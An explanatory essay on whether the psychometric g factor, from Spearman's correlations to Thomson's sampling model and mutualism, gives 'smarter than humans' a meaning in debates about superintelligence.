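# The g factor as a reply to the claim that intelligence is not one thing

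## Why do some say superintelligence makes no sense, and how is g used in reply?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the debate about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence depends on this definition. In September 2026, President Trump proposed "super intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly as a better name for frontier AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) counts such language among the "broken metaphors" that mislead the public and lawmakers about computers.

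Some critics hold that intelligence is many separate skills, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. One common reply appeals to g, the general factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and g is the single statistical dimension that summarises what the tests have in common. The dispute is over whether a finding about human test-takers can support a claim about machines.

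### The objection

The best-known statement of this objection is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a climb from fish to humans, which biologists dropped because every living species has behind it the same roughly three billion years of successful reproduction. He sees no more reason to believe in a ladder of minds. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because researchers have many measures for many types of cognition and no single measure for all of them. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is less capable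 in other ways.

Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything: "You can only have tradeoffs." He compares a mind that does a bit of everything to a Swiss Army knife, which does each job passably but worse than a specialised tool. He therefore expects machines to beat humans in many dimensions without any single machine doing everything better, just as industrial machines together outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine does all three.

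Kelly says that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but he also predicts that no single entity will outperform humans at everything they do. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the prediction is meaningful only if it is clear what such an entity would be. So "smarter than humans" has at least one meaningful sense in his own essay, and he argues that trade-offs make it impossible for anything to be smarter in that sense.

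The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can be good with some and very bad with others. To get a single number, someone has to list the types of task, weight them, and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such method is arbitrary, because if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible Model Y will give it a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, with odd mistakes even in its strong areas.

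Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and until recently Meta's leading AI researcher, objects to the word "general". In a podcast interview that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans only seem general to themselves. He argued that humans are bad at chess, unlike machines, because good play requires searching a large tree of possible moves and human brains lack the memory for it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers a brain general because its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also gave more weight to humans having invented chess than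 to their playing it imperfectly.

This exchange has less to do with g than it seems to. Hassabis is talking about what one mind could learn, whereas g describes how people differ from one another. If all humans had identical abilities, they could still be as general as Hassabis says, but there would be no g to find because there would be no differences to summarise. LeCun also isn't denying that machines could surpass people. The Decoder reports his view that humans would stay in charge even of AI far more capable than they are.

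Critics keep raising the objection in new forms. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published on 2 December 2026, Brock complained that AI companies talk about intelligence as an amount, and that the assumption behind this "has never been earned". He recalled that the psychologist Edwin Boring conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as the new tests measured it, had to be defined as the capacity to do well on them.

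### Unrelated skills, or related skills with no common scale

These critics make at least two claims, and the evidence bears on them very differently. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that shows how closely two measurements go together across a group. Height and weight correlate positively among adults, because taller people tend to be heavier. A correlation of zero means there is no such tendency, and a negative correlation means high scores on one measure tend to go with low scores on the other.

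The strong version of the objection is that mental skills are unrelated, or nearly so, which would mean that knowing how well someone reasons with numbers tells you almost nothing about how well they read. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this claim when they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that humans have several distinct intelligences, and when they mention poor correlations among types of intellectual skill. Anyone can check this factual claim by giving people tests of different mental skills.

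The weaker version is that no single scale can rank all minds, even though skills are related, at least among humans. It asserts less, so it is harder to refute. Suppose mind A scores 9 on language and 3 on vision, while mind B scores 4 and 8. If the two skills count equally, A and B tie at 6. If language counts for 70 per cent, A wins by 7.2 to 5.2. If vision counts for 70 per cent, B wins by 6.8 to 4.8. The ranking depends on the weighting, and the scores alone can't determine which weighting is right.

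Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the problem of weights would partly go away if there were a real and measurable general intelligence underlying performance across many domains, but they doubt that there is one. People who appeal to g think psychologists found it long ago.

### The reply from g

Psychologists give the same people a test battery, a set of different mental tests such as vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation of shapes and recall of digits. Scores on all the tests correlate positively with one another, a finding called the positive manifold. Psychologists extract g from those correlations using a statistical method called factor analysis. The intelligence researcher Richard Haier said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that any battery of mental tests can be used, provided a large and diverse group of people takes it.

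The g factor is compatible with the existence of separate abilities. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (2026) describes hierarchical models with g at the top, broad abilities such as processing speed and short-term memory below it, and individual tests at the bottom. A believer in g would therefore agree with a critic who points out that people have different strengths.

The reply to Kelly then runs in four steps:

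1. Human abilities correlate: people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.
2. A general ability explains this.
3. Minds of other kinds, including machines, can be placed on the same dimension.
4. So "far smarter than humans" has a meaning: it means far above the human range on that dimension.

People who give the reply seldom write out all four, and it is easy to skip from the first to the last. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander comes closer than most to giving the whole argument in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He was answering a critic on Twitter who thought that people worried about an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) were Platonists who treated intelligence as a pure essence that a machine could have more and more of.

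Alexander begins with physical strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for an endless list of claims about grip, lifting and fighting. The shorthand works because those claims are nearly always true or false together. It fails in close cases. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger in the ring while Schwarzenegger lifts more, and the word "stronger" isn't precise enough to make one of them objectively stronger. Alexander adds that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had no correlation with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights.

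He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but the question of whether he was smarter than Beethoven may have no answer. As evidence that mental skills do go together, Alexander cites the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which mathematics and verbal scores correlate at 0.72. Each score therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The SAT is a fair stand-in for an intelligence test here. In *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, Frey (2019) reviews repeated findings that SAT scores correlate substantially with measures of general cognitive ability.

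This first step weakens Kelly's claim about trade-offs, at least among humans. Suppose everyone had the same total ability and people differed only in how they divided it among *k* skills, each varying equally from person to person. Because the total would be fixed, the average correlation between skills would have to be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −1 for two skills and about −0.11 for ten. People who were better with numbers would tend to be worse with words. The actual correlations are positive, so some people are better than others at most of what the tests measure, and nothing about minds in general rules that out.

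Skills could still compete for resources inside each brain and correlate positively across people, if some brains have more resources than others. Similarly, a household that spends more on its home has less left for its car, yet families with large homes tend to have expensive cars because incomes differ. But this kind of trade-off does little to support Kelly's argument. If more resources improve every skill, then a machine with enough resources could beat humans at every task, even if specializing would have made it better at some of them.

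The reply starts to go beyond the data at the second step. A pattern can be real without having a single cause, so g could have several causes even if, as Haier insists, it is no statistical artifact. Alexander is comfortable with this. He says there are many specific reasons why strong arms go with strong legs, such as healthier and younger people having better muscle throughout the body. He also allows that SAT scores might go together partly because some students have had better tutoring or a better childhood diet, or are just good at taking tests. His shorthand requires only reliable correlations. The steps from humans to machines also require a cause, because without knowing why the skills go together in people, nobody can say whether they should go together in anything else. Psychologists have proposed several explanations that involve no general ability at all.

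Alexander bases the third step on the "bitter lesson" of his title. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general learning methods with more computing power keep beating systems with human expertise built in. If AI improves mostly because developers train larger models on more data, then many of its abilities should rise together, and it becomes natural to call some models more intelligent than others.

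*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that humans share a g largely because they share an architecture: nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs. AI systems can lack any of these. GPT-4, the leading model when the post appeared, might have scored in the 99th percentile on a written exam about football but could not have taken a practical one. According to the post, whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car is not a good question. One commenter accepted that AI systems have no g of the human kind but suspected that the amount of computation would play much the same role. Researchers could settle this disagreement by giving AI models their own batteries of tests.

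The last step also assumes that the dimension continues well above the human range. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Readers who took up that question in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued that evolution selected humans for reproducing, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had also pushed them to the limit of what is possible at any particular mental task. That seems right, but the argument considers each task separately, so it gives no reason to think that the tasks lie along a single dimension.

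### Replies that do without g

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) answers Kelly by name without mentioning test scores. He accepts that intelligence has many facets and that comparing the Go program AlphaGo with Google's search engine is meaningless, but he still offers two answers.

His first reply is that a machine could exceed humans in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's standards. In the language and vision example above, a mind C that scored 10 and 9 would beat both A and B under any weighting, so there would be no need to argue over weights. Bostrom's definition works in nearly the same way, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains rather than a high total. Critics can still ask who chooses the domains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel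 object that people pick the tasks humans happen to care about. They also think that a machine with superhuman strengths and some remaining gaps is much more likely than one that outperforms humans nearly everywhere. But in making that forecast about superintelligence, they accept that the word has a meaning.

Russell calls the assumption in his first answer rather strong, and his second answer doesn't need it. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and the phrase "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless. Russell writes that this would be "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", who survive only because humans allow it. Kelly could accept this and say that humans owe their position to a particular bundle of abilities, including language, rather than to a larger amount of one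 thing. He could then still deny that intelligence is a ladder, but this would no longer count against superintelligence, because a machine with the right bundle could put humans where chimpanzees are now. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, similarly argues that a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee at some point, even though nobody can name the day. Even arguments for an intelligence explosion may not need a single scale. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* thought that they still hold, only slightly weaker, when intelligence is a bundle of capacities.

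So the danger does not depend on g, and neither does the basic meaning of "superintelligence". Mostly, g would add grounds for predicting a machine's abilities. Russell's first answer describes a machine that is ahead everywhere but gives no reason to expect one, and if abilities were independent, building it would take a separate advance in each. If a single dimension lay behind them, progress on some would improve the rest, and a few tests would help predict abilities that nobody had tested. It would also help with mixed cases, which Russell's first answer does not cover, such as a machine that is better at ninety things and worse at ten. The correlations between tests would supply the weights, with a test counting for more the more closely it correlated with the others. But those weights would come from human test-takers, and they would be meaningful for a machine only if the second and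 third steps of the argument hold.

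## What does the general factor in human test scores show?

The evidence that human abilities correlate begins with the English psychologist Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which compared children's school performance with how finely they could tell apart two tones, two shades or two weights. Earlier attempts to find such a link had mostly failed. At Columbia University, researchers gave students 22 tests and found an average correlation of 0.09 among the tests and 0.06 between the tests and course marks. Spearman blamed their methods, because they had examined students three at a time and rushed through all 22 tests in 45 minutes while also noting the shape of each student's nose and ears.

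Spearman tested 24 children at a village school on their perception of light, weight and sound. He also collected three rankings of their intelligence, one for cleverness at school and two for common sense. The two oldest children provided the common-sense rankings, according to Testa and Brandes (2024), in *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work*. All nine correlations between a sense and a ranking were positive, averaging 0.38. At a preparatory school, he had age-adjusted examination results for 33 boys in classics, French, English and mathematics, and he tested how well they could distinguish musical pitches. He also had a ranking of musical talent for the 22 boys who took music lessons. Again, every correlation was positive, from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French.

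Spearman also invented a correction for measurement error. A test that gives the same child very different scores on different days can't correlate strongly with anything, so the observed correlation understates the real one. He divided the observed correlation by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the correlations between repeated measurements of each quantity. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target made of numbered bands. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, his own rounds with one another at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. The corrected figure is 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same series of numbers.

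For the village children the same calculation gives 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. Spearman concluded that whatever the intelligence rankings had in common was identical to whatever the senses had in common. This was far too strong a conclusion to draw from 24 children, and the data were rough enough to give a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He was more careful about what the common element might be, writing that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and so allowing that it might not be a single cause.

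### The one-factor model

Spearman's idea leads to a simple model in which each score has two parts:

score on test *i* = loading*ᵢ* × g + a part specific to test *i*

The scores and g are standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply each person's two scores together and average over everyone. Every term containing a specific part averages out to zero, which leaves:

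correlation of tests *i* and *j* = loading*ᵢ* × loading*ⱼ*

Six loadings therefore have to reproduce all fifteen correlations among the six measures from the preparatory school. The best-fitting loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music.

| Pair | Loadings multiplied | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.96 × 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
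| Classics and mathematics | 0.96 × 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| English and mathematics | 0.80 × 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| French and music | 0.88 × 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| English and pitch | 0.80 × 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| French and pitch | 0.88 × 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics and pitch | 0.75 × 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

All fifteen predictions are accurate to within about 0.06. The model can also be tested without estimating the loadings. The classics–English correlation times the mathematics–music correlation should equal the classics–music correlation times the English–mathematics correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. Both products are 0.40. Other sets of four measures fit less well. For classics, French, English and mathematics, two products that should be equal are 0.52 and 0.47.

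But the pitch and music figures come from only 22 boys, and in a group that small an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly 0 to about 0.7. Spearman also found an exception in his own data. Two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French exercises, which a single general factor can't explain. Later researchers, with more tests and more people, found many such clusters of related tests.

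### Variance explained and the first principal component

French and English marks correlated at 0.67 in Spearman's table. As with the SAT scores, squaring the correlation gives the share of variance they have in common, which is 45 per cent. Squaring a factor loading gives the share of a measure's variance that g accounts for. This is 56 per cent for mathematics, which has a loading of 0.75, and 42 per cent for music, which has a loading of 0.65. The average over all six measures is 63 per cent.

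Many researchers instead estimate g with the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. For Spearman's table it captures 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the one-factor model. The component captures more because it picks up some of the variance specific to each test, including measurement error, which the factor model leaves out. Even if six tests were unrelated, the first component would capture a sixth of the variance.

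Major (2010) argues in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* that researchers should not treat the first principal component and g as interchangeable, especially when the test battery is small. He cites a survey of published studies in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses used the first principal component as g. The percentage of variance a study attributes to g may therefore be somewhat inflated, depending on the method used.

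Spearman's 63 per cent is also unusually high. In a Scottish sample that took the eleven tests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ battery, the loadings ran from 0.48 for a speeded symbol-copying task to 0.83 for vocabulary. Squaring and averaging them gives 48 per cent. g typically accounts for between 40 and 50 per cent of the differences in test scores, so about half or more come from something else.

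### Larger datasets and other batteries

The American psychologist John Carroll did the most extensive work on the abilities below g. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) he reanalysed more than 400 of other researchers' datasets. He first grouped tests that correlated especially closely into narrow skills. He then used the correlations among those skills to identify eight broad abilities, including reasoning with new problems, acquired knowledge, memory and visual perception. Finally, he analysed the correlations among the broad abilities, which gave him g. His three-stratum model has dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, the broad abilities in the middle and g at the top.

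The g factor would be little use in answering Kelly if it depended heavily on which tests a psychologist chose. Wendy Johnson and colleagues checked this in 2004 with 436 adults who had taken three separately developed batteries. They extracted a general factor from each and found correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 between them. *Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the check with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones, but the correlations between general factors were at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar puzzle tasks.

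These are correlations between factors in a statistical model that removes measurement error, so one person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. They still weaken the argument by Chilson and Schwitzgebel that any way of combining tasks into one number is arbitrary. Among humans, two varied lists of mental tests produce nearly the same general dimension, even if nobody agreed in advance which tests to include. The Cattell result shows that the lists have to be varied.

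Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked for g in existing data from poorer countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. They reasoned that if g were a product of Western culture, it should be hardest to find there. Warne reports the numbers in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of the testing company RIOT IQ. The 97 datasets covered 50,103 people, and 71 of them produced a single factor in the first analysis. The other 26 produced several factors, and in 23 of those a second analysis found a general factor above them. In a smaller study, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

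Warne and Burningham warn that their results cannot be used to compare the ability of different societies. Researchers would first have to show that the tests work the same way in each group. So finding g in two populations, even two human ones, does not by itself put them on a common scale.

### Are the correlations built into the tests?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that psychologists have selected for the correlations they find. One way to validate a new intelligence test is to show that it correlates with existing ones, so a test that didn't correlate would be unlikely to enter a battery. Shalizi also pointed out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the first principal component gives every test a positive weight, whatever produced the correlations.

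The mathematical point is correct, so extracting a general component from a positive manifold adds no evidence of a common cause beyond the manifold itself. But the claim about selection can be tested, because some psychologists built batteries to measure abilities they believed were separate and had no reason to favour tests that correlated. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave people 56 tests and identified seven "primary mental abilities", which he at first treated as independent. He later accepted that they correlate.

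A more recent example is the Cognitive Assessment System (CAS), whose designers based it on a theory of four mental processes (planning, attention, and two ways of handling information) instead of on g. In *What does the cognitive assessment system (CAS) measure?*, Keith et al. (2001) gave 155 schoolchildren aged 8 to 11 both the CAS and the Woodcock-Johnson III, a conventional battery, and concluded that the CAS does not measure the four processes it was meant to. Major lists the study among those in which general factors from different batteries correlated at close to 1.

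School achievement tests provide further evidence, since they are designed to cover reading, writing and mathematics as schools teach them. Kaufman et al. (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from achievement tests in samples of 2,520 and 4,969 people. The two factors were not identical, but their correlation was high, averaging 0.83, and it generally rose with age.

So the positive manifold cannot come mainly from researchers keeping only the tests that correlate. A milder kind of selection is harder to rule out. Most mental tests take a few minutes, have right answers and reward people for following instructions. Nobody has a complete list of mental skills from which to draw a random sample, so skills outside the usual tests could still correlate less.

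### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner thinks this is true of some of the abilities that matter most. His theory now lists eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (control of one's own movements), interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (recognising and classifying things in nature). If they are largely independent, people's scores on a test of one should correlate only weakly with their scores on a test of another.

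Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory of eight intelligences in *Beyond g* (2006). They gave 200 adults two tests for each intelligence and found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests had substantial loadings on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. This supports Gardner in part, since control of one's body seems fairly separate from reasoning. But his theory made the wrong prediction about the abilities that most people would call intellectual.

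Gardner replied that many of the tests relied on language and logic, so people skilled in those would do well even on tests meant to measure something else. That could have raised some of the correlations. But to show that it explains the general factor, his supporters would need tests of the eight intelligences that avoid this problem, and the scores would have to be uncorrelated.

### What g leaves out

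A positive correlation can be very small. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog essay that defends g, reports the correlations among 29 tests in the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery. All are positive, but they range from 0.728 down to 0.046. The lowest is between remembering words and recognising incomplete pictures, which share 0.2 per cent of their variance. People who are well above average on g can still be poor at particular things.

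Psychologists also disagree about the broad abilities below g. Carroll counted eight, while a later model that builds on his work has ten. Johnson and Bouchard prefer three: verbal ability, perception and the mental rotation of images. It is also hard to say which abilities are closest to g. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* discusses a puzzle in the data from Kaufman and his co-authors, where reasoning with new problems was the broad ability closest to g, but the individual tests with the highest loadings were tests of acquired knowledge. Major cites two studies which found that single-factor models give too much weight to knowledge tests. The weights change somewhat with the statistical method, which matters if the correlations are supposed to supply the weights for ranking minds.

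A score on g is also purely relative. It measures how far a person is above or below a group's average, relative to how much the group varies. The scale has no absolute zero, so a score can't show that one person is "twice as intelligent" as another.

Finally, g may explain less among the most able people. Spearman noticed this in the 1920s, and psychologists call it his law of diminishing returns. According to menghu's blog summary of Arthur Jensen's book *The g Factor*, g accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ range than in the lower half, and narrower abilities account for more. A meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling (2017) supported the law. The effect is hard to measure, however, because tests that are too easy or too hard for a group can produce a similar pattern by themselves, as Aja Murray, Hannah Dixon and Wendy Johnson showed in 2013. If the effect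 is real, abilities are less strongly correlated near the top of the human range, where anyone using g to describe a superintelligence would have to start extrapolating.

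## Can abilities correlate without one general ability behind them?

The positive manifold establishes that human abilities correlate, which is the first step of the reply to Kelly. The second step is the claim that a general ability explains the correlation. People use the letter g for both claims. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity.

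A factor can summarize a set of measurements well without causing them. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi gives the example of ten measurements of different car models. Their first principal component rises with price, engine size, weight, length and everything else he included except gas mileage, so it roughly measures how big a car is. It describes the cars well, but there is no hidden "bigness" in a car that makes its engine powerful and its wheelbase long.

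Psychologists call a variable "reflective" if it causes the measurements and "formative" if it results from them. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most models of intelligence treat g as reflective. A fever is reflective because it makes several thermometers agree. The cost of living is formative because economists calculate it from the prices of bread, rent and fuel, and it causes none of them. At least three models produce a positive manifold in which g is only formative.

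### Thomson's sampling model

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson published the oldest of these models in 1916, after experimenting with dice. In the model's later form, the mind contains many small elements, which he called "bonds". He did not specify what they were, but they could include inherited traits, habits and pieces of knowledge. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

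Suppose there are 1,000 elements, all independent of one another and equally variable, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the elements it draws on. Test A draws on 400 and test B on 600. By chance, about 60 per cent of A's elements will also be among B's, which makes 240 shared elements. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the two totals multiplied together, or 240/√(400 × 600) = 0.49. If *pᵢ* is the fraction of all the elements that test *i* draws on, the general formula is:

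expected correlation of tests *i* and *j* = √(*pᵢ* × *pⱼ*) = √*pᵢ* × √*pⱼ*

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with √*p* in place of the loading. Tests A and B behave exactly like tests with g loadings of 0.63 and 0.77. Squaring Spearman's loadings therefore translates his results into Thomson's terms. Classics, with a loading of 0.96, would draw on about 92 per cent of the elements and music on about 42 per cent.

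Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 11 tests, the number in an older edition of the Wechsler battery. Each test drew on up to 500 abilities from a common pool and up to 500 that no other test used, for a total of 2,766 abilities across all the tests. He gave 1,000 simulated people random values for every ability, so that no two abilities were correlated. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. Factor analysis still produced a general factor that accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to reject a single factor. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new random selections, the general factor accounted for an average of 29 per cent of the variance.

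Shalizi doesn't present this as a realistic model of the mind. He points out that a single factor fits the simulated data too well, whereas real batteries such as the Wechsler fail the same check. Real tests form clusters, which purely random selection from one pool doesn't produce. Thomson allowed for several smaller pools, which could produce clusters if, for example, verbal tests drew mostly on one pool and spatial tests on another.

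Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, updated the model and showed that it accounts for existing data as well as Spearman's does. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain. Testing more people would not distinguish them, because factor analysis uses only the correlations. If both models imply the same correlations, a larger sample only measures them more precisely.

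In a notebook on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, last updated in July 2025, Shalizi suggests looking at the scores themselves. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a line, a plane or some other restricted surface, whereas the thousands of elements in Thomson's model impose no such restriction. But Spearman's model also gives each test a specific part. If those parts are stable abilities rather than noise, expected scores can fall anywhere under his model too.

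Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, thinks Thomson merely divided g into parts, because any element can in principle contribute to any test and so is already a small general ability. Tredoux adds that Thomson never explains why such elements exist. The objection has some merit, since a person's total across all the elements is a real quantity, and people with a higher total will tend to do better on most tests. But two people can have the same total with almost no strengths in common, and nothing in the model makes the elements rise or fall together. Thomson resisted the idea that he had only shown g to be composite. He thought the causes behind the factors were "an inextricable tangle".

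### Mutualism

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) repeats three objections to the sampling model from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks seem to overlap a great deal. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is odd if most abilities share their parts.

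They proposed instead that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. The mathematics comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

growth rate of *xᵢ* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* × (sum over every other ability *j* of *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*)

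Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends mainly on biology. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. In the first part of the equation, growth slows as the ability approaches its limit. The second part adds the help from other abilities, which increases as they develop.

An ability stops growing when it equals its own limit plus the help it receives. With two abilities that help each other by the same amount *m*, this gives:

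*x₁* = *K₁* + *mx₂* and *x₂* = *K₂* + *mx₁*

Solving the pair of equations gives:

*x₁* = (*K₁* + *mK₂*)/(1 − *m*²) and *x₂* = (*K₂* + *mK₁*)/(1 − *m*²)

Each adult ability now depends on both limits. If *m* = 0.3 and a person's limits are both 10, both abilities end up at 14.3. If the limits are 12 and 10, the abilities end up at 16.5 and 14.9, so raising only the first limit raises both abilities.

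Suppose the two limits are independent across people and equally variable, with variance *v*. The covariance of the adult abilities (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is 2*mv*/(1 − *m*²)², and each has a variance of (1 + *m*²)*v*/(1 − *m*²)². Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation:

correlation = 2*m*/(1 + *m*²)

For *m* = 0.3, the correlation is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55, even though the limits don't correlate. The value of *m* has to be less than 1, because otherwise every gain in one ability would cause an equal or larger gain in the other, and both would grow forever.

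Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on the abilities were independent, and the help between every pair had a strength of 0.05. The adult abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted them well. The researchers then removed the help and gave everyone limits that correlated at 0.5, as a general cause might produce, and the results looked almost the same. When they made the help stronger within groups of four abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), they got four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. The positive manifold also remained when the help varied at random and almost a fifth of the links were negative, so that some abilities held others back.

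Measuring the abilities more finely would in principle distinguish mutualism from sampling. If sampling is right, tests correlate only because they share elements, so tests of single elements should not correlate. Under mutualism the abilities themselves have become correlated, so finer tests would not remove the correlation. Mutualism also answers the objection about brain damage. Two abilities that helped each other grow in childhood may operate separately in an adult, so an injury can destroy one and leave the other intact.

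### Process overlap theory

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles Thomson's model, except that the overlap is not random. Solving a test item takes many mental processes. Some are specific to one kind of test, such as mental rotation in spatial tests (Troche et al., 2021). Others are executive processes, which control attention and keep information in mind while a person works on it. Tests of every kind need some executive processes, so these account for most of the overlap between different kinds of test, such as verbal and spatial ones.

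Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that the shared processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose that solving a spatial puzzle requires both keeping track of intermediate steps and rotating a shape correctly, and that a person succeeds at tracking 50 per cent of the time and at rotation 90 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the person solves 45 per cent of the puzzles. Perfect rotation would raise this only to 50 per cent. Poor tracking would also limit the person's score on verbal puzzles, however large their vocabulary.

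This helps explain two of the puzzles about g. Reasoning with new problems would be closely related to g because it depends more on executive processes and less on specialised ones. And g would explain less of the variation in test scores among the most able people, as Spearman's law of diminishing returns states, because their executive processes seldom hold them back and how well they do depends on specific strengths.

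The theory involves no single general ability, because different tests need different combinations of several executive processes. Kovacs nevertheless found that data simulated from the theory fit a model with a general factor at the top. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and that attributing the correlations to a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation".

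The theory predicts that executive processes should be closely related to reasoning ability, but results so far offer little support for this. One reanalysis isolated what is specific to three of these processes (suppressing distractions, switching between tasks and clearing outdated information from memory) and found only small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning. General processing speed mattered more. These results don't refute the theory, because executive processes are hard to measure in isolation, but its central mechanism has less support at present than the theory's fit to the correlations might suggest.

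### Watching abilities grow

Correlations at one point in time fit all of these models, so it makes sense to follow people as they develop. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues did this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with visual patterns, then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. If abilities help each other, people with larger vocabularies should improve more at reasoning, and better reasoners should gain more vocabulary.

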